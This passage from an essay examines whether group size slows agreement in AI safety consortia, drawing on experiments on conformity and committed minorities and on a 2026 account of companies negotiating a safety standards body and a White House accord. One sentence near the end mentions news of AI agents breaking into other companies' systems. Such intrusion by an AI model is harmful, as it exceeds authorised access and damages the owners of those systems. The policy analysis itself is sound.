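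The Open Secure AI Alliance has 120 members, far too many for shared governance, so it makes sense for the Linux Foundation to run it. In the theory, though, an administrative organisation also needs members to agree fairly closely on goals. Members that joined to develop open security tools probably agree on that aim, but they may not agree about revealing their own security failures. If they don't, the alliance might come to rely on its strongest member for direction. NVIDIA, which announced the alliance, would be an obvious candidate, and other members would then have to worry about how far the alliance served NVIDIA's interests.

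An administrative organisation can circulate drafts, arrange meetings and suggest compromises. This may well prevent some disputes, but under a unanimity rule every member still has a veto.

### A fair test of size

To find out whether size itself slows agreement, researchers need to compare groups that differ in size but are otherwise alike. A large consortium could create such groups from its own members. Suppose it has 120 members, with 30 each from AI developers, security companies, cloud providers and business customers. It could divide them at random into five groups of 4 and five groups of 20, with each kind of member making up a quarter of every group. All ten groups would then draft the same short document, such as a requirement on how soon to report a security incident, under the same decision rule.

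The organisers would record how long each group took, how strict its text was and whether it gave up. Every group would face the same problem, and the groups that failed would stay in the data. If size made no difference, all five small groups would finish before any large one only 1 time in 252, so that result would be strong evidence that size slows agreement. Ten groups are too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the alliance could repeat the exercise with other documents.

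The alliance could also repeat the test under different voting rules, randomly regrouping the members each time. If larger groups were slower under unanimity but not under a two-thirds rule, it could speed up its work by changing the rule, without turning anyone away.

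## Whether a determined minority fades or prevails as a group grows

A member that dislikes a proposal can try to persuade the others or, if the decision rule allows it, block the proposal alone. A veto is as strong among 120 members as among three. Under majority rule, a lone vote soon stops mattering as the group grows, as the deciding-vote calculation showed, but that calculation assumed that nobody changes their mind. Psychologists, economists and physicists have studied whether a few determined people can change everyone else's minds. Their subjects were mostly students, online volunteers and simulated agents, so this section's conclusions about consortia are inferences.

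### A lone dissenter and one ally

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to judge the length of a line after hearing confederates, other people in the room who were secretly working for him, give a plainly wrong answer. *The power of social influence*, a later replication, reports that with six confederates, about 35 per cent of the volunteers on average went along with the wrong answer.

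In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that a single opponent had almost no effect on a subject's answers. Subjects erred 13.6 per cent of the time when two people contradicted them and 31.8 per cent of the time when three did, but adding more opponents made little further difference. If companies behaved in the same way, a lone dissenter would feel about as much pressure in a consortium of four as in one of 120.

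A single ally made much more difference, and evidently didn't have to be right. When one confederate broke with the rest by choosing an answer even further from the truth, conformity fell to 9 per cent, according to Themantic Education's *Key Study*. In another version, a confederate answered correctly six times and then joined the majority, and conformity rose again to about a third.

Growth can help a dissenter, because a larger group is more likely to contain an ally. Suppose each of the other members has a 5 per cent chance of sharing the dissenter's view. The dissenter then has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one ally in a group of three, and a 99.8 per cent chance in a group of 120.

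Asch varied the number of opponents and whether they all agreed. His volunteers had no money at stake and could not block anything. A company's delegate answers to head office, and so is unlikely to change position out of embarrassment. Asch's results may apply better to whether the delegate speaks up. For example, a small company that privately thinks a test is too weak might say so only after someone else has.

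### Minorities in groups that need unanimity

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) had 36 students at computers each choose red or blue. The students could change colour as often as they liked, but they could not talk, and each saw only the choices of a few neighbours in a network. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 chose the same colour within a minute, so every student had a veto. Some students would earn $1.25 if the group settled on blue and $0.75 if it settled on red, and others the reverse. In some games the researchers strengthened these preferences by changing the payments to $1.50 and $0.50.

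In 27 of the 81 games, a minority of 6, 9 or 14 students preferred one colour, and the researchers gave them the positions with the most neighbours. The groups reached unanimity in 24 of these games, every time on the minority's colour. Most players started with the majority's colour and then switched. When the minority had only six members, the group usually drifted away from the minority's colour for the first 20 seconds before adopting it.

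The other 54 games had two camps of 18, and the groups agreed in only 31 of them. Contact between the camps helped, as groups agreed in 14 of the 18 games in which most links ran between the camps, but in only 17 of the other 36. People may seek out such contact if they can. *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* describes a similar game in which groups of six had conflicting incentives and some players could choose their own links.

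Across all 81 games, groups agreed most often when only one side had strong preferences. They agreed in 22 of those 27 games, and the side with strong preferences won 18 of the 22. Groups agreed in 19 of 27 games when both sides had weak preferences and in 14 of 27 when both had strong ones. A faction with strong preferences therefore seems to make agreement easier when the other side is fairly indifferent, but stalemate more likely when the other side also feels strongly.

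Every player could veto agreement, but hardly any persisted in doing so. Only five of the 26 failed games failed because a player held out against all their neighbours for more than the last two seconds. Stubborn players tended to earn more, yet even the highest earner accepted the colour that paid them less in 27 of the 55 successful games. A player who blocked agreement lost money along with everyone else, whereas a developer that prefers having no rule at all could block agreement without losing anything.

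Kearns and colleagues varied the minority's size, the strength of preferences and the pattern of contact, but always used 36 people. Their results therefore can't show how a group's growth affects a minority's chances. Every minority also held the best-connected positions, so a minority with ordinary positions might have lost. In a consortium, a large cloud provider might be similarly well connected, although a mailing list that everyone reads would reduce its advantage.

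Smaller groups don't necessarily reach unanimity more easily. Jones and Christakis (2024), in *Bringing Leaders of Network Sub-Groups Closer Together Does Not Facilitate Consensus*, recruited 3,456 people for 216 groups of 16. Each group had two teams of eight that preferred different colours, and five minutes to agree. Members earned $1.25 for their preferred colour or $0.75 for the other, plus a bonus that shrank with time. When players saw their neighbours' choices accurately, only 24 of 72 groups agreed. In the earlier experiment, evenly divided groups of 36 agreed in 31 of 54 games. The two experiments used different networks, participants and time limits, so the comparison doesn't show that larger groups do better.

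Each team also had a leader, chosen at random and marked only by a gold border. Jones and Christakis varied the distance between the two leaders from one link to four and found no clear effect on agreement. Leaders were more likely than other players to follow their neighbours. When three neighbours showed the colour that a leader didn't want, the leader chose it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for ordinary players in equivalent positions.

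False information hindered agreement more. When each link not involving a leader had a 5 per cent chance of showing the wrong colour, 18 of 72 groups agreed, and at 10 per cent only nine did. Companies that misread one another's positions could likewise miss a deal that all of them would accept. The result about leaders is harder to apply, because the leaders in the experiment, unlike company executives, couldn't make an offer.

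### How a quarter of a group changed a convention

A minority can also win without any formal decision, if enough members find it convenient to copy what others do. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired group members at random and showed each pair the same picture of a face. Each person typed a name for the face, and both gained 10 cents if the names matched or lost 10 cents if they didn't.

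Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates all switched to a different one and kept using it. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. The largest unsuccessful minority was 21 per cent. In the five groups with 25 per cent or more, minorities of 25 to 27 per cent won over 72 to 100 per cent of the other participants, and a minority of 31 per cent won over everyone. In one pair of trials, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

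The researchers' model explains why the change is sudden. Each ordinary member remembers the last 12 names that partners used and chooses the most frequent. Suppose ties are broken at random and only the committed minority uses the new name at first. An ordinary member will then choose the new name only about 0.3 per cent of the time if the minority is 15 per cent of the group, but about 3.4 per cent of the time if it is 25 per cent. Each of these choices puts the new name into someone else's memory. The effect dies out with a 15 per cent minority, but with a 25 per cent minority, more people hear the new name, so more use it, until the old one disappears.

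In simulations with up to 100,000 agents, Centola and colleagues found that the share of committed members needed to overturn a convention hardly changed with group size and settled at about 24 per cent. As with votes, the effect of growth on a minority then depends on whom the group admits. Five committed members can overturn a convention among 20 people. If the group grows to 120 and nobody joins the five, they fall to 4 per cent and should fail, because a group of that size would need about 30.

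The share needed to win depends on what the other members want. In the simulations, a committed minority could still win when ordinary members valued the established name twice as much as the new one. When they valued the new name twice as much, under 10 per cent was enough. The researchers therefore stress that 25 per cent isn't a universal figure.

The experiment varied the minority's share and kept the pattern of contact the same. It didn't test group size, since all ten groups were similar in size. Participants had no reason to care which name won, and they didn't know how many people were in their group. The nearest equivalent in a consortium would be a choice between two labels for the same kind of incident, where every company only wants to match its partners. A company facing a costly rule would count the votes, consult its lawyers and perhaps leave, none of which the participants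 could do.

### A model with a threshold of 10 per cent

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, found a much lower threshold in a different model. Each member holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At the start, a committed fraction $p$ holds A and everyone else holds B. The model then repeats these steps:

- It picks a speaker and a listener at random.
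- The speaker states an opinion, choosing at random if it holds both.
- If the listener already holds that opinion, both of them drop the other one.
- If the listener doesn't hold it, the listener adds it and so holds both.

Committed members can speak and listen, but they never change. In a finite group A always wins in the end, because everyone else can be converted and the committed members cannot. The time $T$ that this takes depends on whether $p$ is above or below a critical value $p_c$ of about 10 per cent. In a group of $N$ members that can all talk to one another,

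$$T \sim e^{\alpha(p)N} \quad \text{if } p < p_c, \qquad T \sim \ln N \quad \text{if } p > p_c.$$

Here $\alpha(p)$ is a positive number that gets smaller as $p$ approaches the threshold, and one unit of time is $N$ conversations. If the share of committed members stays the same, doubling the membership below the threshold squares the exponential factor, so a factor of 100 becomes 10,000. Above the threshold, with the share again unchanged, a group of 10,000 takes only about twice as long to convert as a group of 100. Growth can thus protect the majority even when the minority grows in proportion, but only if the minority is below the threshold.

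The threshold is lower than in the naming experiment largely because members of this model change their opinions more easily. Someone who has heard A once can drop B after the next conversation about A, whereas a participant with a 12-name memory needs to hear the new name repeatedly. Xie and colleagues write that their model suits cases where people lose little by changing their opinion. Most proposals that would make a company redesign its testing or delay a product don't fit that description.

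The threshold varies with the assumptions. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) describes a version in which members differ in their commitment and the threshold lies between 10 and 40 per cent. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent across empirical studies and models. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a smaller committed minority can prevail when the other members hold more varied opinions. A determined group of companies might likewise find it easier to win over a consortium with ten competing drafts than one that had already settled on a draft.

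### Meetings of two, five and forty

A consortium's members often meet in working groups, so the size of a meeting can change while the consortium's membership stays the same. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) extends the model of speakers and listeners to meetings of any size. One member states an opinion, and the meeting settles on it with probability $\beta$ if every listener already holds it, but cannot settle otherwise. If the meeting settles, everyone present except the committed members drops the other opinion. If it doesn't, any uncommitted listener who lacks the stated opinion adds it.

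For a committed minority of 1 or 3 per cent, the outcome depends on $\beta$, the probability that a meeting that could settle does. When $\beta$ is high, the old majority keeps wiping out the new opinion. When it is very low, both opinions survive. At values in between, the minority can convert everybody. In one simulation, based on recorded contacts among 327 people at a French high school, a single committed member did so in 95 per cent of runs with $\beta$ at about a third. Members' reluctance to settle helped the minority because it also stopped the majority from wiping out the new opinion.

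The range of $\beta$ in which the minority converts everyone narrows as meetings grow from two people to five, then widens again in much larger meetings, such as those of 40. A larger meeting is less likely to contain only people who already know the minority's opinion, but it converts more people at once when it does. The second effect outweighs the first only at large sizes.

The rules let committed members persuade others, but also give them a kind of veto. A committed member never adds the old opinion, so no meeting where that member is a listener can settle on it. An ordinary member who hasn't heard the new opinion can block it only once, because they add it on hearing it. If 3 per cent of the population is committed, at least one committed member will be present in about 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, 14 per cent of meetings of five and 70 per cent of meetings of 40. Part of the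 minority's strength in large meetings may come from this veto.

Iacopini and colleagues also tried a weaker rule, under which a meeting can settle if just one listener holds the stated opinion. The range of $\beta$ that favoured the minority then extended steadily upwards as meetings grew. The effect of size therefore depends on the rule for agreement, even in simulations. The researchers varied the size of meetings and the minority's share, and call for experiments with people. Their results suggest that moving a dispute from a working group of five to a plenary of 40 could change who prevails, but they don't show whether a consortium should admit a hundredth member.

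### Cabinets and the number 20

Some groups stay divided even though none of their members is committed in advance. *To how many politicians should government be left?* (Klimek, Hanel and Thurner, 2008) compared the sizes of 197 national and territorial cabinets with measures of development and government quality. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson had suggested, half in jest, that cabinets stop working well at around 19 to 22 members. The paper found that countries with cabinets of more than about 20 members tended to score below the world average.

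The correlations look very strong, from −0.73 for government effectiveness to −0.88 for human development and political stability. But the researchers calculated them after averaging all countries with the same cabinet size, which hides most of the differences between those countries. Canada, with 32 cabinet members, and New Zealand, with 27, are exceptions. Large cabinets were also more common in Africa and Asia, so other regional differences could explain part of the pattern. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since the researchers suggest that cabinets may grow where they have little real power and a seat is less exclusive.

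Their model gives a reason why group size could matter. Each member has one of two opinions and is in contact with up to eight others. A member switches when more than 60 per cent of its contacts hold the opposite opinion, which with eight contacts means at least five. Five neighbouring members who agree therefore keep their opinion, because each has at most four contacts who disagree. The model updates members one at a time, in random order, until none of them would switch.

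With fewer than ten members, everyone is in contact with everyone else, and the group always reaches consensus except when eight members split four against four. Between 10 and about 18 members, each additional member raises the chance of lasting disagreement by 1.3 percentage points. Above about 20, each raises it by 0.65 points. At about 20 members, two members can have no contacts in common, and the group has room for four separate coalitions.

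The number 20 depends on the assumption of eight contacts. With six contacts, the change comes at a different size and disagreement is more likely. A consortium that wanted to avoid entrenched coalitions could therefore try mixing its working groups instead of shrinking its membership.

Klimek and colleagues varied group size while limiting the number of contacts members had. A coalition of five neighbours can survive in a group of any size, though it would need far more members to win over a large one. The five can block a decision only if the decision rule allows that few members to do so. Otherwise the rest can outvote them without persuading them.

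### Members with no strong view

New members may weaken an intense minority's influence even if they have no opinion. In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (2011), Couzin and colleagues trained golden shiners, a small shoaling fish, to swim towards one of two coloured targets. When the minority had the stronger preference, it could lead the whole shoal to its target. Adding untrained fish returned control to the majority. The untrained fish tended to follow their neighbours, more of whom belonged to the majority, so the size of each group mattered more than the strength of its preference.

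*Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality* describes a related experiment in which people played a voting game. They paid a small fee to vote for one of two options, and those who voted with the majority received one and a half times that fee. Abstaining was free. Groups switched from one option to the other by passing through periods of high abstention. When participants couldn't abstain, each consensus ended much sooner. The game gave neither side a stronger preference, so it supports the idea that neutral people steady a group but doesn't show that they weaken a determined faction.

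Universities and business customers might play this part in an AI consortium, if they are neutral and follow whichever view is most common. Companies that depend on one developer would behave more like a bloc.

### What an experiment on firms would have to vary

The studies of persuasion mostly leave out vetoes, and the experiments with vetoes never change the size of the group.

| Study | Total size | Minority's share | Pattern of contact | Can one member block the outcome? |
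|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asch | Varied by changing the number of opponents | Usually one person | Everyone answers aloud | No |
| Kearns and colleagues | Always 36 | 17 to 50 per cent | Varied | Yes |
| Jones and Christakis | Always 16 | 50 per cent | Distance between leaders varied | Yes |
| Centola and colleagues | 20 to 30, without a test of size | Varied | Random pairs | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Varied in simulation | Varied | Mostly open to all | No |
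| Iacopini and colleagues | No systematic test | Varied | Size of meetings varied | Only within a meeting |
| Klimek and colleagues | Varied in simulation | None committed | Up to eight contacts each | No |

An experiment on bargaining between firms would have to separate the number of holdouts from their share. It could compare groups of six with one holdout, groups of 24 with four, and groups of 24 with one. The first two have the same share of holdouts, so a difference between them would suggest that group size matters. Comparing the groups of 24 with each other would show what happens when the holdouts' share falls but group size stays the same.

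Each kind of group would need to bargain under unanimity and under a two-thirds rule. The researchers should state the rule before anyone speaks, because a holdout that knows it can be outvoted may accept a compromise early.

They would also have to vary what happens when talks fail. In one version, as in the colour games, nobody would earn anything without an agreement. In the other, a holdout might earn $100 if talks failed and $60 under the proposed rule, while everyone else would earn $60 if talks failed and $100 under the rule. A holdout could then profit from blocking, as a real company might. If members could pay one another, the others might buy the holdout's consent.

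Three kinds of group, two decision rules and two sets of payments make 12 conditions. Ten groups in each would require 2,160 players, fewer than Jones and Christakis recruited online. Testing each condition with and without a right to leave would double that to 4,320. Players who left would keep their own earnings without following the rule, so the researchers would need to record both whether a rule passed and how many members it still covered.

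Players would need to be able to talk. *Does communication help people coordinate?* added instant messaging to a colour game with 20 people, so this is practical even in fairly large groups. To make the players more like companies, each firm could have a negotiator and a second person who must approve any concession. That would double the number of people again, and experienced company lawyers would be much harder to recruit than online volunteers. A smaller trial with professionals could at least show whether professionals bargain like the volunteers.

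Finally, the researchers would need to ask every player privately, before and after the talks, which rule they thought best, because the votes alone would not show whether anyone had been persuaded. A holdout that votes yes but still prefers its original position has yielded to pressure or payment. If the other players have come to prefer the holdout's position, it has persuaded them.

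## The attempts of 2026 to found a common AI safety standards body

During 2026 some AI companies tried to create a common safety body while others worked against it. This was a real but uncontrolled case of bargaining with holdouts, and some of the most important conversations took place in private with President Trump. Essays, interviews and official statements confirm parts of the story, but the rest comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

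### Trump cancels an order in May

The White House acted first, preparing an executive order in May that would have let AI companies voluntarily submit frontier models to federal agencies up to 90 days before release, to be checked for dangerous capabilities. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. He said he disliked the draft and didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls from Musk, Zuckerberg*, which draws on several American news reports, attributes his decision to phone calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI.

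Companies had already disagreed about the order. OpenAI's lobbyist broadly supported it, while other companies wanted to cut the review from 90 days to 14. Sacks reportedly first signalled that he could accept the draft. He then objected that a voluntary review might become compulsory in practice, although the text ruled out compulsory approval.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July. It explicitly included the step Sacks had feared, in which the voluntary review would become a condition of selling in the United States once the tests had proved reliable.

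The new body would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. Any model that met the thresholds would count as a frontier model, whoever built it. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test these models for cyber and biological dangers and for ways around their safeguards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* adds that developers would be expected to publish technical details, secure their own systems, vet key staff and fund safety research properly. If the tests uncovered a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Because of antitrust law, a slowdown would probably be the hardest part of the plan to carry out without government backing.

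Hassabis told The Economist that it was important for the scheme to be more than "just an industry body", in an interview that Hindustan Times republished as *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*. He also thought an ordinary government agency would be too slow and lack the right resources. He liked FINRA as a model because the industry pays for it but the state gives it enforcement powers.

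Hassabis wanted the body to open before the end of the year. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described the administration's response as very positive and said the other leading laboratories agreed with him at a high level. That was his own account of private talks, but the administration does seem to have taken an interest. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report from three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal.

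### Public support and different designs

Within a week the plan had attracted well-known supporters. Fortune (2026) named Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, along with the chief executives of the payments company Block and the cloud storage company Box. Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, both called the plan thoughtful.

None of this committed anyone to submit a model for testing. Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wanted different designs. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the start. Altman had called for an international effort coordinated by the United States. All three men wanted America to take the lead and the rules to cover only the most powerful models, but they had not agreed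 on who should have the final say.

### The approaches to Trump

On 17 September The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang had each spoken to Trump in recent weeks to oppose the new body. Besides raising their worry about entrenchment, they told him they preferred the administration's existing light regulation, according to *젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득해 AI규제기구 무산*, another Segye Ilbo article on the Journal's story. NDTV Profit adds that government officials told AI executives an agreement was proving difficult because other chief executives kept contacting the president to object.

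These accounts all repeat one newspaper's reporting, so their agreement doesn't make it more reliable. The reporting does have some separate support. Three days earlier, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) mentioned reports that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. Zuckerberg and Huang had also argued publicly against outside regulation.

Musk's position is less clear. He called the plan thoughtful in July, and in September he publicly agreed with an essay by Amodei arguing for controlling the pace of AI development. He also suggested that the leading companies test one another's most advanced models before release, according to Récord's *Musk, Zuckerberg y Jensen Huang presionan a Trump contra nuevas reglas*. If the Journal's sources are right, he may have objected more to who would run the tests than to testing itself.

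The White House drafted an executive order for a body run jointly by government and industry, but the order stalled. 李, relaying The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, while Stan writes that the order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true. 세계일보 reports that Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross favoured stronger oversight, while Sacks and others kept urging Trump to regulate as little as possible. The three executives may only have strengthened the side Trump was already listening to. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax in the week of the Journal's report, so he might well have rejected the order without hearing from any of them.

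### Three companies continue without the government

By then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on their own body, the Standards Authority. OpenAI confirmed the work in a statement on 15 September, reported by The Straits Times. Nearly everything else known about the body comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They said it would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

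李 gives the fullest account of what the Authority would do. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should keep their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with a centre within the US Commerce Department that already tests some models. Part of the group thought the centre lacked the resources to test frontier models adequately.

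The choice of leaders was just as unsettled, and the working group had not yet approached some of the candidates. The people being discussed for senior posts reportedly included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former technology advisers to Presidents Trump and Biden, with Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a possible scientific adviser. The list suggests that the companies wanted people whom both political parties would trust, and perhaps people who could reassure competitors.

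Membership may prove the most difficult question. The first round of evaluations was not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would choose the benchmarks used to decide this, so a body that three companies had set up would determine when a fourth company's model needed evaluation, which is close to what the objectors feared. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a more general concern that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation without solving the problem.

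The objectors had reportedly opposed a government-backed body because three laboratories might dominate it. Their success led those laboratories to plan a private body with no government supervisor. The private body is much less of a threat to outsiders, however, because the voluntary Authority can only ask Meta to take part, whereas Hassabis's body could eventually have kept Meta's models off the American market.

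Whether the Authority opened in late 2026 remains unconfirmed. A White House statement on 3 December about its work with AI companies, as reported by CNA, covered a different agreement and did not mention the Authority.

### The White House Accord

That agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. Trump told federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as the full title in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* shows. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) refers to the Accord by this subtitle.

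Zuckerberg was the Accord's main author, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea reportedly came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped to gather support. Semafor had three sources and Politico had five, so this account is better sourced than the account of the private talks in September. Two of Politico's sources also said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico, though Zuckerberg publicly called the Accord a start that the whole industry could accept.

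The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Huang for NVIDIA. Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and the heads of the chip company AMD and the software company Palantir attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but didn't sign it. Not signing doesn't show that a company objected. Palantir, for example, isn't known for building frontier models, so it might have had little reason to sign.

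The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
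- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

A company could do all of this without showing its results to a competitor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. Since each company can choose its own auditor, two signatories could pass audits of very different difficulty. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop industry standards, so a common method may come later.

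The Accord has no penalties or legal force, though its text allows that its measures may one day become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't explain what the committee would do.

### The dates set in December

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it planned to introduce controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The companies promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, which is weaker wording than the rest.

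These dates can be used to identify a company that does nothing, but they are much less useful for identifying one that does its work badly. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, give it very little access and still meet the deadline. The first deadline was only four weeks after the meeting, so any company not already looking for an auditor would have had to choose one quickly.

### Comparing the Accord with the planned Authority

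Hassabis's original proposal belongs in the comparison too, because it was the version the three laboratories hoped the government would support.

| | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published on 14 July | A plan in September | Signed on 29 September |
| Members | Every frontier developer, voluntarily at first | Three companies preparing it, with terms for others undecided | The same three, plus Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA |
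| Main obligations | Submit models up to 30 days before release and follow security and research practices | Follow standards on outside testing and incident reports | Set up internal controls and hire an auditor |
| Common tests | Written by the new body | Common standards planned | None so far |
| Deadlines | Body to open by the end of 2026 | Launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Steps inside each company by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
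| Enforcement | Eventually, no US release without passing | Not decided | No penalties |

The Accord requires less of its members than either of the other two would, but it is the only one that companies are known to have signed. The table compares the Accord's finished text with the Authority's plans. This favors the Authority, because the three laboratories might weaken their rules on incident reports once their lawyers read the first draft.

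The Accord and the Authority could also work together, since companies need auditors under the Accord and the Authority plans to certify auditors. The three laboratories could satisfy both by hiring certified auditors. Meta would have to either trust an auditor certified by a body its competitors run or hire an uncertified one and face questions about how strict it was.

### What each position can claim

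Supporters of small groups can point out that the three laboratories carried on after the government-backed plan stalled. The laboratories didn't need Zuckerberg's consent, and they could plan for testing and incident reports, which the larger group left out of its text. But they were no faster. The six companies agreed on a one-page text within about a week of the state dinner, while the three laboratories still had no charter or chief executive ten weeks after Hassabis's essay. This doesn't show that larger groups are faster, because a page that requires little is much quicker to write than the rules of a new institution.

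Supporters of wide membership can claim that the Accord covers Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA, which might have stayed out of the Authority indefinitely. An audit at Meta could find a serious problem that even the strictest rules at Anthropic would not uncover. But six technology companies are a narrow group by the standards of the argument for breadth, because no customers, academics or independent security researchers signed.

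The third position, that interests matter more than numbers, fits the episode best. The six signatories were the three companies planning the Authority and the three whose leaders had reportedly opposed a government-backed version. The opponents signed after one of them had drafted a text that required little of them. NVIDIA probably gave up least, since it earns most of its money from chips. Still, it's easy to explain an outcome by interests once it is known, and the same explanation would have been available if Meta had refused to sign.

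The December deadlines offer a better test because all six companies accepted the same text and dates. If interests matter most, the three companies planning the Authority should hire their auditors earlier, or give them more access, than the three that reportedly opposed it. If companies' positions on the Authority made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three planners would finish hiring before any of the others. That order would be suggestive but not conclusive, because NVIDIA does different work from the rest and the laboratories already had more practice with outside testers.

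Microsoft doesn't fit neatly into any of the three positions. Its chief executive endorsed Hassabis's plan in July, then attended the September lunch but didn't sign a much weaker text. If companies drop out as obligations grow, Microsoft should have been among the first to sign. It also isn't one of the three companies preparing the Authority, although it founded the Frontier Model Forum with them. A company's absence from either list of members therefore doesn't show that it would reject the terms.

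### Why the episode can't isolate the effect of size

The membership doubled from three to six, and the obligations became weaker. This could reflect the trade-off between breadth and depth in treaty theory, or the opposition of the three added companies, whose leaders had all reportedly fought the earlier plan.

Suppose we score the strictness of an agreement from 0 to 10, with invented scores of 8 for the planned Authority and 2 for the Accord. One explanation for the drop is that each added member lowers the score by 2, whoever it is, so three more members lowered it by 6. Another is that size has no effect and the least willing member sets the level, which fell to 2 because one of the new members would accept nothing stricter. Both explanations fit these scores. A group of six whose three new members all wanted a score of 8 would score 2 under the first explanation and 8 under the second,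 but nobody formed such a group in 2026.

The Authority would also be a permanent organisation, while the Accord is a single page. The Accord had a White House lunch as its deadline, but the Authority had only a hoped-for launch date. News of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems may also have made executives more willing to sign something by late September than in July.

Trump's role makes it even harder to learn about decision rules. Suppose the six companies had voted on the government-backed body, with the three laboratories in favour and the other three against. The proposal would have failed under a simple majority, a two-thirds rule or unanimity. If Microsoft had joined as a seventh member and voted in favour, the four votes would have been enough for a simple majority but not for either of the other rules.

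Since nobody counted votes, Trump could sign an order that most companies opposed or drop one that most supported, and support from another fifty companies might have influenced him less than one phone call. In May the calls came within a day of the planned signing, which suggests that timing and access mattered a great deal. The outside holdouts had something close to a veto over any plan that needed the president, provided that he listened to them, but they could not veto a private agreement among three companies.

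The cancelled order in May isn't a second independent case. The president was the same, and both times Sacks argued against regulation and Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly objected. If this president dislikes new rules for AI, both plans would have failed no matter how many companies supported them.

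## How size matters differently for test methods and incident reports

The effect of adding members depends on the kind of safety work. A shared test becomes more useful with each developer that runs it. An incident report can hurt the company that files it, and each new member of a reporting scheme might leak the report, exploit it, or read everyone else's reports without ever filing one.

### What another developer adds to a shared test

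Developers can easily compare their results only if they use the same test. Suppose six developers split evenly between two tests. Each test allows three pairwise comparisons, for a total of six. If all six developers use the same test, there are 15 comparisons, and a seventh developer adds six more. The seventh developer costs the others nothing unless they share the cost of running the test.

Members may still disagree about which test to use, and the delay should again depend mainly on the number of rival camps. But a developer that joins after the test is chosen makes more comparisons possible without reopening the dispute. A consortium can therefore let a few members choose a test and then invite everyone to use it, though latecomers may suspect that the founders chose one that favors their own models.

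Tests involve secrets too, because a developer that sees the questions beforehand can train its model on them. But one administrator can hold the questions, no matter how many developers take the test.

Holdouts also have less power over tests than over incident reports. Anyone with access to a released model can usually test it, whether or not its developer has joined the consortium. Testers need the developer's help only for some work, such as testing a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. But an incident inside a company may stay unknown unless the company reports it.

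### Two large bodies that worked on tests

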